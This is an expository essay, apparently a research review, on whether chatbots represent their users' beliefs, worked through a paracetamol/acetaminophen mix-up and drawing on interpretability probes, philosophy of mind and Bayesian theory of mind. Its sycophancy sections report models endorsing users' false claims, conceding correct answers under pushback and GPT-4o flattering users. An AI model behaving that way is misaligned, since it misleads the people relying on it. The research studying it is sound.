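# Whether language models attribute propositional beliefs to their users

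## What does it mean for a chatbot to track what its user believes?

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to come next in a text. A chatbot is a language model trained further to write the assistant's side of a conversation. A good reply often depends on what the user believes, including any false beliefs. It is unclear whether chatbots arrive at such replies by representing the user's beliefs as beliefs or by a simpler process that produces the same words.

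A user might write, "I avoid acetaminophen because of my liver, so I take paracetamol." Acetaminophen and paracetamol are two names for the same drug, so this user is taking the drug they mean to avoid. A chatbot might correct them ("Those are the same drug, so if you need to avoid one, you need to avoid both"), flatter them ("Good thinking, it's wise to look after your liver"), or miss the mistake and just give the usual adult dose of paracetamol, 500 to 1000 mg every four to six hours.

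The correcting reply may need little more than the fact that the two names refer to the same drug. If one name is substituted for the other, the message reads "I avoid paracetamol because of my liver, so I take paracetamol", and a system could detect that contradiction in the text without representing the user as confused. It may not even need to detect the contradiction. *SAFE* (2025), a paper on getting models to attribute their sentences to sources, reproduces a ChatGPT reply to someone whose doctor had recommended a pill called ben-u-ron. ChatGPT described the pill as a brand of paracetamol, "also known as acetaminophen". This was an ordinary explanation, since the user had made no mistake about the names, but it would look like a correction if it appeared in reply to the liver message.

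A reply that addresses the user's confusion seems to need more. The user never wrote that these are different drugs; a reader has to infer that belief, mostly from the word "so". "It's an easy mix-up, since packets in different countries carry different names" suggests that the model has inferred it too, but doesn't prove it, because people often write that sentence after this mistake and a model can learn what people often write.

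The flattering reply is also ambiguous because the model may lack the fact about the names, or it may have the fact and state it if asked. Telling these cases apart requires a separate question. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) did something close to this with five models, all now old, that could match brand names of drugs to generic names almost perfectly. They sent requests that treated one drug as two, along the lines of "Tell me why acetaminophen is safer than tylenol" (Tylenol is a brand of acetaminophen). GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini went along with all 50 requests. When the prompt also gave permission to refuse and a cue to recall the drug names, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 and gave the right reason. So the fact was available to the models but did not shape their default replies.

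Chen and colleagues describe the models as aligning with the user's "implied incorrect belief". That is probably more than the result supports. A request can presuppose something its writer doesn't believe (Chen and colleagues mention typos), and a model can comply without any view of what the writer thinks.

### Holder, attitude and content

Philosophers call belief a propositional attitude, meaning a mental state that someone holds towards a proposition, which is a claim that can be true or false. If a user wrongly believes that paracetamol and acetaminophen are different drugs, the holder is the user, the attitude is belief, and the proposition is that the drugs are different. Each part affects how a chatbot should reply. For example, a user who wonders whether the drugs differ is asking a question, and a user who says their mother thinks they differ may not need correcting.

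To attribute a belief is to represent that some holder believes some proposition, and the attribution can be right when the proposition is wrong. "The user believes that the drugs differ" is true. "The drugs differ" is false. Talk about what a chatbot "knows" about a mistaken user therefore tends to run together things that need separating:

- The model's own view of the claim. Given a neutral question, does it answer that paracetamol and acetaminophen are one drug?
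- Its beliefs about the user. From the message, a model might encode that the writer is a layperson, or has a liver complaint. Facts like a person's age, education or health are user attributes.
- Its attribution of a belief to the user. Does the model encode that this user takes paracetamol to be something other than acetaminophen?

("Belief", said of a model, means something thin here: information that the model encodes and that can shape what it outputs. Whether models believe things in the way people do is a separate dispute.)

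A model could have its own view of a claim, represent an attribute of the user, or represent what the user believes, each without the other two. With only its own view, it could correct a mistake in a message as a spell-checker corrects a word, without representing that the user believes it. With only a user attribute, it could choose simpler language and suggest seeing a doctor, but miss the mistake. If a user writes "I think my landlord's cat is called Biscuit", a model can represent that the user thinks so while having no view about the cat's name. Evidence that a model has beliefs about the user is therefore often no evidence that it takes the user to have beliefs, and vice versa.

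### What goes on inside the model

Replies alone rarely settle which of these a model has, so a good deal of the evidence comes from its internals.

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task, next-token prediction, is to guess each token in a huge body of text from the tokens before it. Developers then train the model further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes these later stages. Supervised fine-tuning uses curated pairs of instructions and responses, and preference training uses pairs of responses in which human annotators preferred one. None of these objectives explicitly includes the user's beliefs. If a model does attribute beliefs to its users, it presumably learned to do so because this helped it predict text or produce responses that people liked.

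While the model processes a text it computes a long list of numbers for every token. These internal numbers are its activations. In the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, the main list at each token goes by the name of the residual stream, and each layer of the model changes it by adding to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the change at layer $\ell$, leaving out some rescaling, as

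$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after the layer, and $h'_\ell$ is the sum of the first two terms. The attention term moves information between tokens through several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes how much weight a token should give to the other tokens available to it, then adds their information to the stream in those proportions. The MLP term works on each token separately and often retrieves facts. In the paracetamol message, a head at the second drug name could bring in information from the first drug name and from "liver", and an MLP could supply the link between the names. This example illustrates the division of labour and is not a finding about any particular model. After the last layer, the model turns the stream at the final token into a probability for every possible next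 token.

### Reading activations and changing them

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a given piece of information from a model's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes that its user is mistaken. They collect a thousand messages, half from users with a false belief about some drug and half from users without one, run each message through the model, and save the residual stream at the last token. They then train a classifier on most of the messages to predict whether the user holds the false belief. The classifier is usually linear, which means it multiplies each number in the saved residual stream by a weight and adds up the results. They test it on the remaining messages, and if it does well, the information is present in the activations.

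A probe built by researchers can recover information from a model's activations even if the model's later layers do nothing with it. Barez and colleagues therefore list "the model uses P" among the claims that nobody should rest on a probe. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), for example, a probe on the final layer recovered the right value 74% of the time, 37 times the chance rate, on trials where the model had output a wrong one. A probe's failure to find information is also poor evidence that the information is absent, as *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes.

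A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than the property it was trained to find. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category whose success may reflect which word is present rather than its category. The imaginary drug probe has this problem badly. If every mistaken user in the thousand messages wrote something false, and every other user wrote something true, the probe could score perfectly by detecting whether the model represents the claim as true, without detecting anything about the user's beliefs. To distinguish the two, the messages would have to include users who repeat a false claim without believing it.

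Steering gets at use by interfering. Researchers average the activations over texts of one kind, subtract the average over texts of a contrasting kind, and so obtain a direction $v$. While the model runs they add some multiple of it:

$$\tilde{h}_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the push. If the output shifts as predicted, this is evidence that the direction plays a causal role. In the standard example, subtracting a model's activations on requests it complies with from its activations on requests it refuses gives a direction, and pushing along that direction can strongly change how often the model refuses. Barez and colleagues caution that even then, the direction may not be the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

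Beliefs raise a further problem, because a direction in a model's activations that makes the model agree more with its user might encode either what the user believes or just a tendency to agree.

### Sycophancy and where it comes from

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user, at the expense of truth or sound judgement. Factual sycophancy is the narrower case in which a model endorses a user's false claim that it would otherwise reject. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) uses a very similar definition. A model that endorses a false claim out of simple ignorance doesn't meet this definition, so the flattering reply about paracetamol is factual sycophancy only if the model has the fact about the names. The agreement must also be excessive. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026)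 points out that a model ought to agree with valid claims and respect genuine preferences, and it counts agreement as sycophancy only in contexts that call for correction, qualification or resistance.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces the worry about sycophancy to a 2021 discussion of AI alignment, in which Cotra used "sycophants" for those who aim only to please you for the moment or to follow your instructions to the letter, regardless of the later consequences. In 2022, Perez and colleagues took early measurements by giving models a short biography of a user, including the user's opinions, and then asking for the model's stance on a question about politics, philosophy or language research. Large models tended to pick the user's side. According to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026), they did so even before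 training on human feedback, which neither increased the tendency nor removed it. Those questions were matters of opinion, but *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found the same pattern with plainly false statements. Models that had rejected these statements tended to agree with them once the prompt said that the user did.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. When the user objected to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Another test is closer to the paracetamol message, because the user makes the error in passing while asking for something else. The researchers asked the assistants to analyze a famous poem, which they credited to the wrong poet. The assistants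 often repeated the wrong name, even though they could name the right poet when asked.

Sharma and colleagues attributed sycophancy partly to human preferences. In 15,000 pairs of responses from a dataset for training assistants, a match with the user's views was among the best predictors of which response people had preferred, though no single feature shifted the odds by more than about 6%. Later work suggests that these preferences are a contributing cause rather than the root cause. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three preference datasets and found only a weak preference for agreeable responses, often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Yang and colleagues followed three families of open models through training and found that their sycophancy scores before preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it.

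Training a chatbot on human approval can do harm when developers weight that approval badly. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began to withdraw the update. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, called the update "overly flattering or agreeable". Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), adds that the model had been validating users' doubts and fuelling their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

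### One reply, two possible causes

Definitions of sycophancy usually mention the user's beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026), for instance, refers to responses that align with "stated or implied beliefs". This definition describes how a response relates to the user without specifying what produced it.

In their own analysis, a chatbot can be sycophantic with a hypothesis as input and no representation of anyone believing it. A user tells the chatbot a hypothesis and gets examples back. An unbiased chatbot would draw the examples from the world, while a sycophantic one draws examples that fit the hypothesis. Even a perfectly rational user who mistakes the sycophantic chatbot's examples for independent evidence will become more confident in the hypothesis without getting closer to the truth. In an experiment, people had three rounds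 with a chatbot to discover the rule behind a set of three numbers. With an unmodified GPT-5.1 model, 5.9% found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the examples came from a random list that ignored their guesses.

A model's reply to the paracetamol message has the same two possible explanations. The model may encode that this user believes the drugs are different, compare that belief with its own view, and correct or compliment the user depending on what its training favoured. Or the words "so I take paracetamol" may just make some continuations more likely than others, regardless of who wrote them. Shapira and colleagues find that a false claim also sways models when someone other than the user makes it, which is one reason to take the second explanation seriously.

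A single reply can't show which of the two causes produced it, since either could produce the same words. The test is whether the state behind the reply has a holder, independence from the truth, an attitude, an aspect (the user believes this of the drug under one name and not the other) and a use. Suppose the pharmacy has run out of paracetamol and the pharmacist offers the user a box labelled "acetaminophen". A model that has only linked the two names has grounds to predict that the user will take it, because it is the drug they always take, but a model that attributes the belief should predict that they'll refuse.

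## What separates attributing a belief from keeping a simpler record?

A chatbot could predict that the user will refuse the pharmacist's acetaminophen without attributing any belief to them. It might just keep a list with "acetaminophen" under "avoids" and "paracetamol" under "takes", without ever having linked the two names for the drug. One correct prediction is therefore weak evidence of belief attribution. Psychologists and philosophers faced the same problem with children, chimpanzees and scrub-jays, and worked out a good deal about what a belief attribution can do that a simpler record can't. Most of it fits under five tests: holder, independence from truth, attitude, aspect and use.

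### The five tests

A belief attribution has to record whose belief it is. Suppose the user adds, "My mother avoids acetaminophen too, but she thinks paracetamol is the same stuff." Offered a box of paracetamol, the user should take it and the mother should refuse. A model that has recorded only that the conversation contains a mix-up about painkillers has no basis for predicting different choices. The psychologist Alan Leslie, in work that began in 1987, proposed a structure for this kind of attribution. In his account, when a child understands that her mother is pretending a banana is a telephone, the child's mind holds a representation with separate places for the person (mother), the attitude (pretending), the object (this banana) and the content ("it is a telephone").

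The quotation marks around that content keep the pretence separate from the child's own view of bananas, and a belief attribution needs the same separation. The attribution is independent of truth if the model can store "the drugs are different" as the user's belief while registering that claim as false. Josef Perner, another psychologist, set a stricter requirement: a child understands belief only when she represents it as a representation, something that can misrepresent its object.

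False beliefs are the critical test because, as the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out in 1978, anyone can predict what a well-informed person will do from the facts alone, without considering what the person believes. He contrasted this with a Punch and Judy show, where children squeal as Punch gets ready to throw a box over a cliff because they know that Judy has climbed out and that Punch thinks she is still inside. Similarly, a chatbot would have to answer correctly, in one conversation, both that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug and that this user, who thinks they are different, expects the word "acetaminophen" not to appear in the paracetamol leaflet.

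Belief is also only one of several attitudes. A user may guess that the drugs differ, hope so, or suppose it for the sake of argument. Knowledge is the hardest to distinguish from belief, because knowing something seems to be believing it and being right. Phillips, Buckwalter and colleagues (2020), in *Knowledge before belief*, reject that account of how people attribute knowledge. They review evidence that nonhuman primates attribute knowledge but not belief, that children represent knowledge earlier than belief, and that people make explicit attributions of knowledge faster than equivalent ones of belief. Antilici, in *Knowledge First*, explains that the order matters because children would have to acquire the concept of belief first if the concept of knowledge contained it. Rakoczy and Proft answer the question in their title, *Knowledge before belief ascription?*, with "yes and no", depending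 on the type of knowledge.

This gives a chatbot a simpler option. Knowledge is factive, meaning that nobody can know something false, so a model could record which of its own stored facts each user doesn't know. The record "This user doesn't know that the drugs are the same" would be enough to prompt a correction, but it wouldn't explain the word "so" in the user's message. Someone who merely lacked the fact might ask the pharmacist whether paracetamol was safe for them, while someone who believes that the drugs differ just takes it.

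The test of aspect comes from philosophy of language. In most sentences, you can swap one name for another name of the same thing and the sentence stays true. Gottlob Frege noticed in 1892 that this fails for reports of what people think, because someone may accept that the morning star is lit by the sun and deny it of the evening star, though both are Venus. W. V. Quine later imagined a man, Ralph, who suspects a stranger in a brown hat of spying. Ralph has also seen a respected member of the community at the beach, without realizing that both men are Ortcutt. Quine distinguished a reading on which Ralph believes *of* Ortcutt that he is a spy, whatever we call Ortcutt, from one on which the description matters, since Ralph would reject the sentence "the man at the beach is a spy". In the same way, our user believes of one drug both that it is bad for their liver and that it isn't. Only the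 reading that keeps the names apart explains why this seems sensible to them.

Aspect is hard for people too. In experiments that Ian Apperly and Elizabeth Robinson published in 1998, many children old enough to pass ordinary false-belief tests went wrong when a character knew an object under only one description, such as a die that was also an eraser. (Rakoczy and others later found earlier success with simpler tasks, so the age is in dispute.)

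A language model might also pass the test without attributing any belief to the user. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one popular method for finding and editing a model's "facts" seems to pick out words more than concepts, so that it treats "cheese" and "fromage" as quite separate. A model that stuck that closely to words would resist swapping the drug names in every context, whatever the user believed. To pass, the model must therefore treat the names as interchangeable when the question is about the drug, but not when it is about what this user believes.

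Last, the attribution should let the model predict words and acts that nobody has mentioned yet, when combined with what the model takes the user to want and to believe about other things. The model should predict that the user will turn down Tylenol if they know it is acetaminophen, be surprised by a liver warning on the paracetamol leaflet, and put the paracetamol back once someone shows them both names on one label. The two-column list gets the pharmacist's box right but gives no grounds for expecting the surprise or the change of mind.

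### Simpler records that look like beliefs

Butterfill and Apperly (2013), in *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind*, asked what someone could represent, short of beliefs, and still keep track of what other people believe. Their analogy is food poisoning. A person with no notion of toxins can avoid many of them by avoiding foul smells, and the question is "whether belief has something like an odour". Their candidate is a relation they call registration, which they build up in four steps:

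1. Bodily movements form units that are directed to goals.
2. An agent encounters an object when it is in her field (roughly, near enough, lit and not behind a barrier). She can't act on an object that she hasn't encountered.
3. She registers an object at a location if and only if that is where she most recently encountered it. To succeed in acting on the object she must register it correctly.
4. When she acts on an object, she acts as if it were where she registers it.

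The fourth step is enough for some false-belief tests. In an experiment by Onishi and Baillargeon, an adult watches a piece of melon go into one box, and the melon moves to another box while she is away. Infants' looking times suggest that they expect her to reach into the first box. Onishi and Baillargeon concluded that the infants attribute a false belief to her. But infants who tracked only where she last encountered the melon would expect the same thing. Butterfill and Apperly argue that someone could do this and that the experiment doesn't rule it out, though they don't claim that infants do.

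A registration has a holder and can be incorrect, so it partly passes the first two tests. But it relates a person to the object itself, not to a proposition about the object. Nobody can register something that never existed, and a registration doesn't include the name by which a person knows an object. Butterfill and Apperly allow registrations to cover properties other than location, so a chatbot might keep a record that relates the user, the drug and "harmful". Since there is only one drug, there can be only one entry, and the chatbot would have to predict that the user will refuse both boxes or accept both. If it attributed beliefs, it would predict that the user will refuse one and accept the other. People show hints of the same limit, as Low and colleagues reported in 2014 that where three-year-olds look in anticipation seems to reflect some of a person's false beliefs, but not a false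 belief about an object's identity.

An even simpler record would leave out the user's relation to the drug and link observable cues directly to a response. Scrub-jays that hid food in front of a competitor will later move it if that competitor is watching. Some researchers think the birds understand what the competitor knows, while Penn and Povinelli attribute the behavior to a rule, roughly that the bird should move food away from wherever it was when that competitor was present. A chatbot might similarly follow a rule that if a message describes someone avoiding X and taking Y, and X and Y name the same drug, it should point out the mix-up.

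The philosopher Robert Lurz calls the general difficulty the "logical problem." A mindreader has to infer mental states from things it can observe, so wherever mindreading would explain a success, a rule linking the same observables directly to the same response would explain it too. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk raised this objection to experiments on chimpanzees. The problem looks worse for language models, because their training text covers most of the ways people ordinarily reveal a mistake and most of the ways others respond.

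One way to distinguish belief attribution from a simpler record is to use a cue that the subject has never seen linked to behavior. Heyes and Povinelli both discussed letting a chimpanzee try on two pairs of goggles, one of them opaque, and then seeing what it expects of a person who wears them. The chimpanzee has never watched anyone act while wearing opaque goggles, so it has no learned rule to apply. For a chatbot, the conversation could introduce a new convention, such as the user putting a star beside any line they are copying from a leaflet and don't believe. A model that attributes beliefs should then adjust all its predictions at once, while a rule learned from ordinary wording should fail.

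Another approach is to count the links between messages and responses. Suppose that four kinds of message reveal the user's mistake and that five responses depend on it. Direct rules need 4 × 5 = 20 links. An intermediate state that the four messages switch on and the five responses depend on needs only 4 + 5 = 9. On one influential definition, which Butterfill and Apperly take from the psychologist Andrew Whiten, theory of mind begins with attributing intermediate states of this sort that play some of the roles of mental states. Researchers can look for the intermediate state in a language model, which they can rarely do in a chimpanzee. Finding one would be evidence against direct rules, but it wouldn't show that the state is about a belief, since a state that represents only "there is a mix-up here" could link the same messages to the same responses.

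The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes that general-purpose processes, such as attention and memory, can produce what looks like mindreading without rules about behaviour. She calls this submentalizing. In some experiments, adults are slower to count the dots they can see when a figure on the screen faces only some of them. They may be computing what the figure sees, or the figure may be drawing their attention to one side as an arrow would. Replacing the figure with an arrow helps distinguish these explanations, because only submentalizing predicts that the effect will remain. A similar test for a language model would use a false sentence that nobody believes, such as the output of a random text generator. If that sentence shifts the model's answers as much as a user's sincere statement does, the shift is poor evidence of belief attribution.

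Zawidzki (2013), in *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly*, complained that most interpreters of such evidence recognize only two options, a full theory of mind or mere generalization about behaviour, and called this a false alternative. The same warning applies to chatbots, because a model that fails the aspect test may still have much more than a rule about wording.

### Does a reliable pattern suffice?

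If a model passes every behavioural version of the five tests, whether it attributes beliefs still depends partly on what one takes a mental state to be.

Dennett's answer is a form of interpretationism, on which having beliefs and desires is behaving in ways that someone can reliably predict by assuming those beliefs and desires. Nothing inside needs to resemble them. Donald Davidson's "radical interpretation" also worked from behaviour alone. Jerry Fodor, the leading representationalist, held that to believe something is to have an inner representation with that content, built out of parts, which plays the causal role of a belief. Dennett's favourite case against him was a chess program. The designer of a rival program remarked that it "thinks it should get its queen out early", which was useful and true to the program's play, though no line of its code had that content. Fodor could accept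 that a general tendency like this needs no inner sentence, but he insisted that when a particular thought causes a particular act, something inside must represent what the thought is about.

For chatbots, the disagreement is about the model's state of attributing a belief, which is itself a belief or something like one. Two hypothetical models show the difference. Across thousands of varied conversations, the first predicts what mistaken users will say and do just as if it attributed beliefs to them, but researchers find that it relies on separate shortcuts with no common internal state. The second has an internal state with separable parts for the user, the attitude of believing, and the content of the belief. That state feeds into its predictions, but other processes often override it, so its replies are erratic. Given the same evidence, an interpretationist should say that the first model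 attributes beliefs and doubt that the second does, while a representationalist should say the reverse.

In practice, interpretationists and representationalists both have reason to study behaviour and inner states. A patchwork is likely to fail in some case that nobody has tried, so an interpretationist has reason to look inside the model too, and a representationalist needs behaviour to find out what an inner state does. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, concede that many accounts of belief don't require inner representations. They look for them anyway, because a language model's behaviour gives limited evidence about its beliefs, while researchers can inspect and alter every number inside it. It seems right to look for inner representations when studying belief attribution as well, as long as they are treated as evidence of attribution and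 not as part of its definition.

### Belief as a role in explaining action

Bayesian theory of mind defines belief by what it contributes to explaining what people do, and puts the definition into equations. An observer sees someone act and asks which combination of goal and belief would make that act sensible. For a single act $a$, a goal $g$ and a belief $b$,

$$P(g, b \mid a) \propto P(g)\,P(b)\,P(a \mid b, g)$$

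The first two terms on the right are how likely the observer thought the goal and the belief beforehand, here treated as independent. The third is how likely someone with that goal and belief would be to act in this way. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, fill it in with

$$P(a \mid b, g) \propto \exp\left(-\beta\, \hat{Q}_g(b, a)\right)$$

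where $\hat{Q}_g(b, a)$ estimates how costly it would be to reach the goal after doing $a$, if the world were as the person believes it to be. The number $\beta$ sets how reliably people choose the cheaper option. A belief enters the calculation only here, as the version of the world in which the person plans.

Take a shopper who passes a box labelled "acetaminophen" and picks up one labelled "paracetamol". They might want to spare their liver or might want any painkiller, with even odds. Suppose that one shopper in five believes that the drugs differ. With some invented but reasonable chances of making this choice, the calculation runs:

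| Goal | Belief | Prior | Chance of picking paracetamol | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare the liver | Drugs differ | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |
| Spare the liver | Same drug | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.040 |
| Any painkiller | Drugs differ | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| Any painkiller | Same drug | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.180 |

The products add up to 0.355. The two rows with the mistaken belief make up 0.135 of that, so the probability that the shopper thinks the drugs differ has risen from 20% to 38%. If the shopper then mentions that they avoid acetaminophen because of their liver, only the first two rows remain possible, and the probability rises to 0.090/0.130, or 69%. If they had instead said that any painkiller would do, it would have dropped back to 20%, because for someone with that goal the choice carries no information about the belief. The same act supports different attributions depending on the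 wish behind it, as the use test requires.

The same calculation can also predict choices. Before seeing the choice, an observer who knew about the liver would have given a 26% chance that this shopper would pick paracetamol. After seeing it, the observer would give about a 65% chance that the shopper will pick it next time, falling to 10% if someone convinces the shopper that the names are synonyms.

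Ying and colleagues tested their model on 100 people, who watched a player in a maze collect keys from closed boxes on the way to a gem. At various points the participants rated statements such as "The player believes that there is a red key in box 1". The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.92, against 0.19 for a version that made no inferences about the player's mind. But an "omniscient observer" that only reported what was in the boxes reached 0.64. The player always knew where the keys were, so the player's beliefs matched the boxes' contents, and a system with only the facts could match the participants' ratings fairly well. This illustrates Dennett's point about true beliefs.

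In the team's next study, *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024), the player no longer knows everything and can be uncertain or wrong. The model defines words for attitudes by thresholds on the probability that the player assigns to a claim. These thresholds, fitted to human ratings, are 0.75 for "believes", 0.95 for "is certain" and 0.20 for "thinks it might be". The player "knows" a claim if the player believes it and it is true. The model again matched people's judgements closely, including judgements about false beliefs. However, Phillips and colleagues deny that people use this definition of knowledge, and a good fit to ratings doesn't show that people represent the attitudes in this way.

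Another limitation is that every such model covers one kind of agent doing one kind of task, as Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026) observe in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*. The pharmacy table can record the shopper's belief about two drugs, but nothing about their mother, the leaflet or what the shopper thinks the pharmacist thinks. Chandra and colleagues suggest that a theory of mind is more like a small programming language, with words such as "knows", "wants" and "thinks" that a reasoner can use to build a new table for each situation. A three-year-old's theory would then be a similar language that can't express false belief. By that standard, a chatbot with a good table for confusions about medicines would pass the use test only for that kind of confusion.

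### When the belief is someone else's

Most proposals for finding beliefs inside AI systems concern the system's own attitudes, and Chalmers's is the most general. He argues that researchers should interpret AI systems in terms of propositional attitudes, because knowing which concepts are active doesn't settle which proposition a system represents. If *kill* and *humans* are active, the system might represent "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the proposition isn't enough either, since a system might represent an earthquake as something that has happened or as something to bring about. His long-term aim is a "thought log", a running list of a system's attitudes. A simple entry for a chess program might record the judgement that a certain move will win, with a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8. To avoid disputes about whether machines have minds, he allows "generalized" attitudes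 that even a thermostat could have.

An entry for a belief attributed to a user must contain one attitude inside another. For example, the model might judge, with credence 0.7, that the user is nearly certain that paracetamol isn't acetaminophen. The model's confidence and the user's can vary separately, so a log that merged them couldn't distinguish a model that is sure its user is hesitant from one that is unsure whether its user is confident.

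Existing methods don't yet produce such entries. The closest method Chalmers discusses is a probe by Feng and colleagues, which detects names and countries in a model's activations, works out which belong together and returns propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". For our user's message, the same method might return "paracetamol differs from acetaminophen", but it wouldn't show whether the model treats this as true, as the user's belief or as something a text happens to imply. To show that the model attributes the belief to the user, a probe would also have to find what links the proposition to the user and marks it as something the user believes.

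Herrmann and Levinstein propose that an internal state counts as belief-like to the extent that it meets four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. They wrote these standards for a model's own beliefs, and each one changes when applied to a belief the model attributes to its user.

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard requires that what researchers decode be mostly true on questions the model ought to get right, because true beliefs should help explain why a model performs well. They liken the standard to Davidson's principle of charity, on which an interpreter starts by assuming that a speaker is mostly right. That is a sensible start for studying what the model itself believes. An attribution, however, is accurate if it matches what the user thinks, so "the drugs differ" is accurate for a user who thinks they do, even if they don't. Researchers can stipulate what an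 invented user thinks but have to ask a real one. They also need many mistaken users, because if most users were right, a probe could again succeed by detecting only truth.

Coherence covers logic and rephrasing, and existing probes have had trouble with both. Herrmann and Levinstein retested a probe that seemed to detect whether a model took a sentence to be true. It scored over 80% on common facts, but its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when they added sentences containing "not". In a belief attribution, "not" can apply either to the believing or to what is believed. A user who has never heard of acetaminophen doesn't believe that it differs from paracetamol, and doesn't believe that they are the same drug either. A user's beliefs may also contradict one another, and a faithful attribution should preserve the contradiction. Rephrasing "A is to the left of B" as "B is to the right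 of A" should normally leave an attribution unchanged, but swapping "acetaminophen" for "paracetamol" should change it for a user who knows only one of the names. A probe that always treated the names as equivalent would impose too much coherence and fail the aspect test.

Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's own beliefs should be. But a model that attributes a belief to a user should at least keep doing so for as long as the user plausibly holds it, and stop once the user has accepted a correction.

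Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects, such as cities and numbers. For attributed beliefs, the method should also work whether the belief is held by the user, the user's mother, or a stranger in a news story. This may be a demanding requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein cite evidence that the direction in which a model encodes truth can differ even between positive and negative sentences about cities. They treat uniformity as the most pragmatic of the four requirements. A model that failed it might still attribute beliefs, but researchers couldn't find the attributions in one place.

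Experiments can distinguish a model's own beliefs from those it attributes to the user by testing how the model uses them. To test a model's own belief, researchers alter the candidate state and check whether the model's answers get worse in the way the change predicts. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model pushed towards falsity about umbrellas would advise someone to go out in the rain with a newspaper. To test an attribution, researchers would push the model towards attributing to the user the belief that the drugs are the same. The model should then predict that the user won't be surprised by the leaflet and won't put paracetamol in the basket, but its answer to a neutral question about the drugs should stay the same. If that answer changes too, the researchers have probably altered the model's own belief about the drugs, or some mixture of that belief and the attributed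 one.

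## How do systems built to correct people represent their mistakes?

Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that keep an explicit record of what a person has got wrong. They can read this record without a probe because the program's designers chose its format. The formats range from logical formulas about what the user believes to a single number for how well a pupil can subtract. Recent systems based on language models often write the record in English.

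### Belief as an operator

Cohen and Perrault (1979), in *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts*, treated talking as a kind of planning. A speaker has goals, some of which concern what the listener should believe, and chooses utterances that will bring them about. To plan like this a system has to write down what the listener believes already, and for that they used an operator, BELIEVE, which takes a believer and a proposition and can go inside another BELIEVE. Let $P$ be the proposition that paracetamol and acetaminophen are the same drug. A system $S$ talking to our user $U$ would then hold

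$$S\ \text{BELIEVE}\ P \qquad\text{and}\qquad S\ \text{BELIEVE}\ (U\ \text{BELIEVE}\ \neg P)$$

Representing a disagreement, as in this case, takes two levels of belief. A successful lie takes three, because the liar believes one thing and believes that the listener believes that the liar believes the opposite. A listener who suspects the lie needs a fourth level.

Suppose that $S$ wants $U$ to believe $P$. The planner works backwards from that goal:

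1. It looks for an action whose effect is that $U$ believes $P$, and finds CONVINCE. This requires that $U$ already believe that $S$ believes $P$.
2. It looks for an action with *that* effect, and finds INFORM. This requires only that $S$ believe $P$, which it does.
3. So it tells the user that the drugs are the same.

The planner never includes an action whose effects it thinks already hold. If its record said that $U$ believed $P$, the plan would be empty and the system would have no reason to mention the names. The attributed belief therefore helps to decide what the system says. (CONVINCE is too easy, as Cohen and Perrault admit, because people don't accept everything that a sincere speaker tells them. They point out that the operator would even let a liar come to believe his own lie, on the grounds that his victim now believes it.)

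Programs of that period that worked out a user's plan from a question typically had one set of beliefs about how actions work, which they treated as both their own and the user's. In 1986 Pollack, in *A Model of Plan Inference That Distinguishes Between the Beliefs of Actors*, and observers, argued that such programs can't respond properly to a user whose plan rests on a mistake. Her demonstration system, SPIRIT, answered questions about computer mail. In her main example, a user wants to stop Tom from reading a mail file and asks how to make the file readable by faculty only. Tom is the system manager, and file permissions don't apply to him. In simplified notation, the system's diagnosis is

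$$\text{BEL}(R, \text{BEL}(Q, \text{GEN}(a, b))) \;\wedge\; \text{BEL}(R, \neg\text{GEN}(a, b))$$

where $R$ is the respondent, $Q$ the questioner, $a$ setting the permissions and $b$ keeping Tom out. GEN means that by doing the one you thereby do the other. A helpful reply gives the command and adds that it won't keep Tom out. If $R$ instead thinks that $Q$ is wrong about being able to set the permissions at all, the reply should say so and suggest another method, such as moving the file to a directory with a password. Different false beliefs lead to different corrections.

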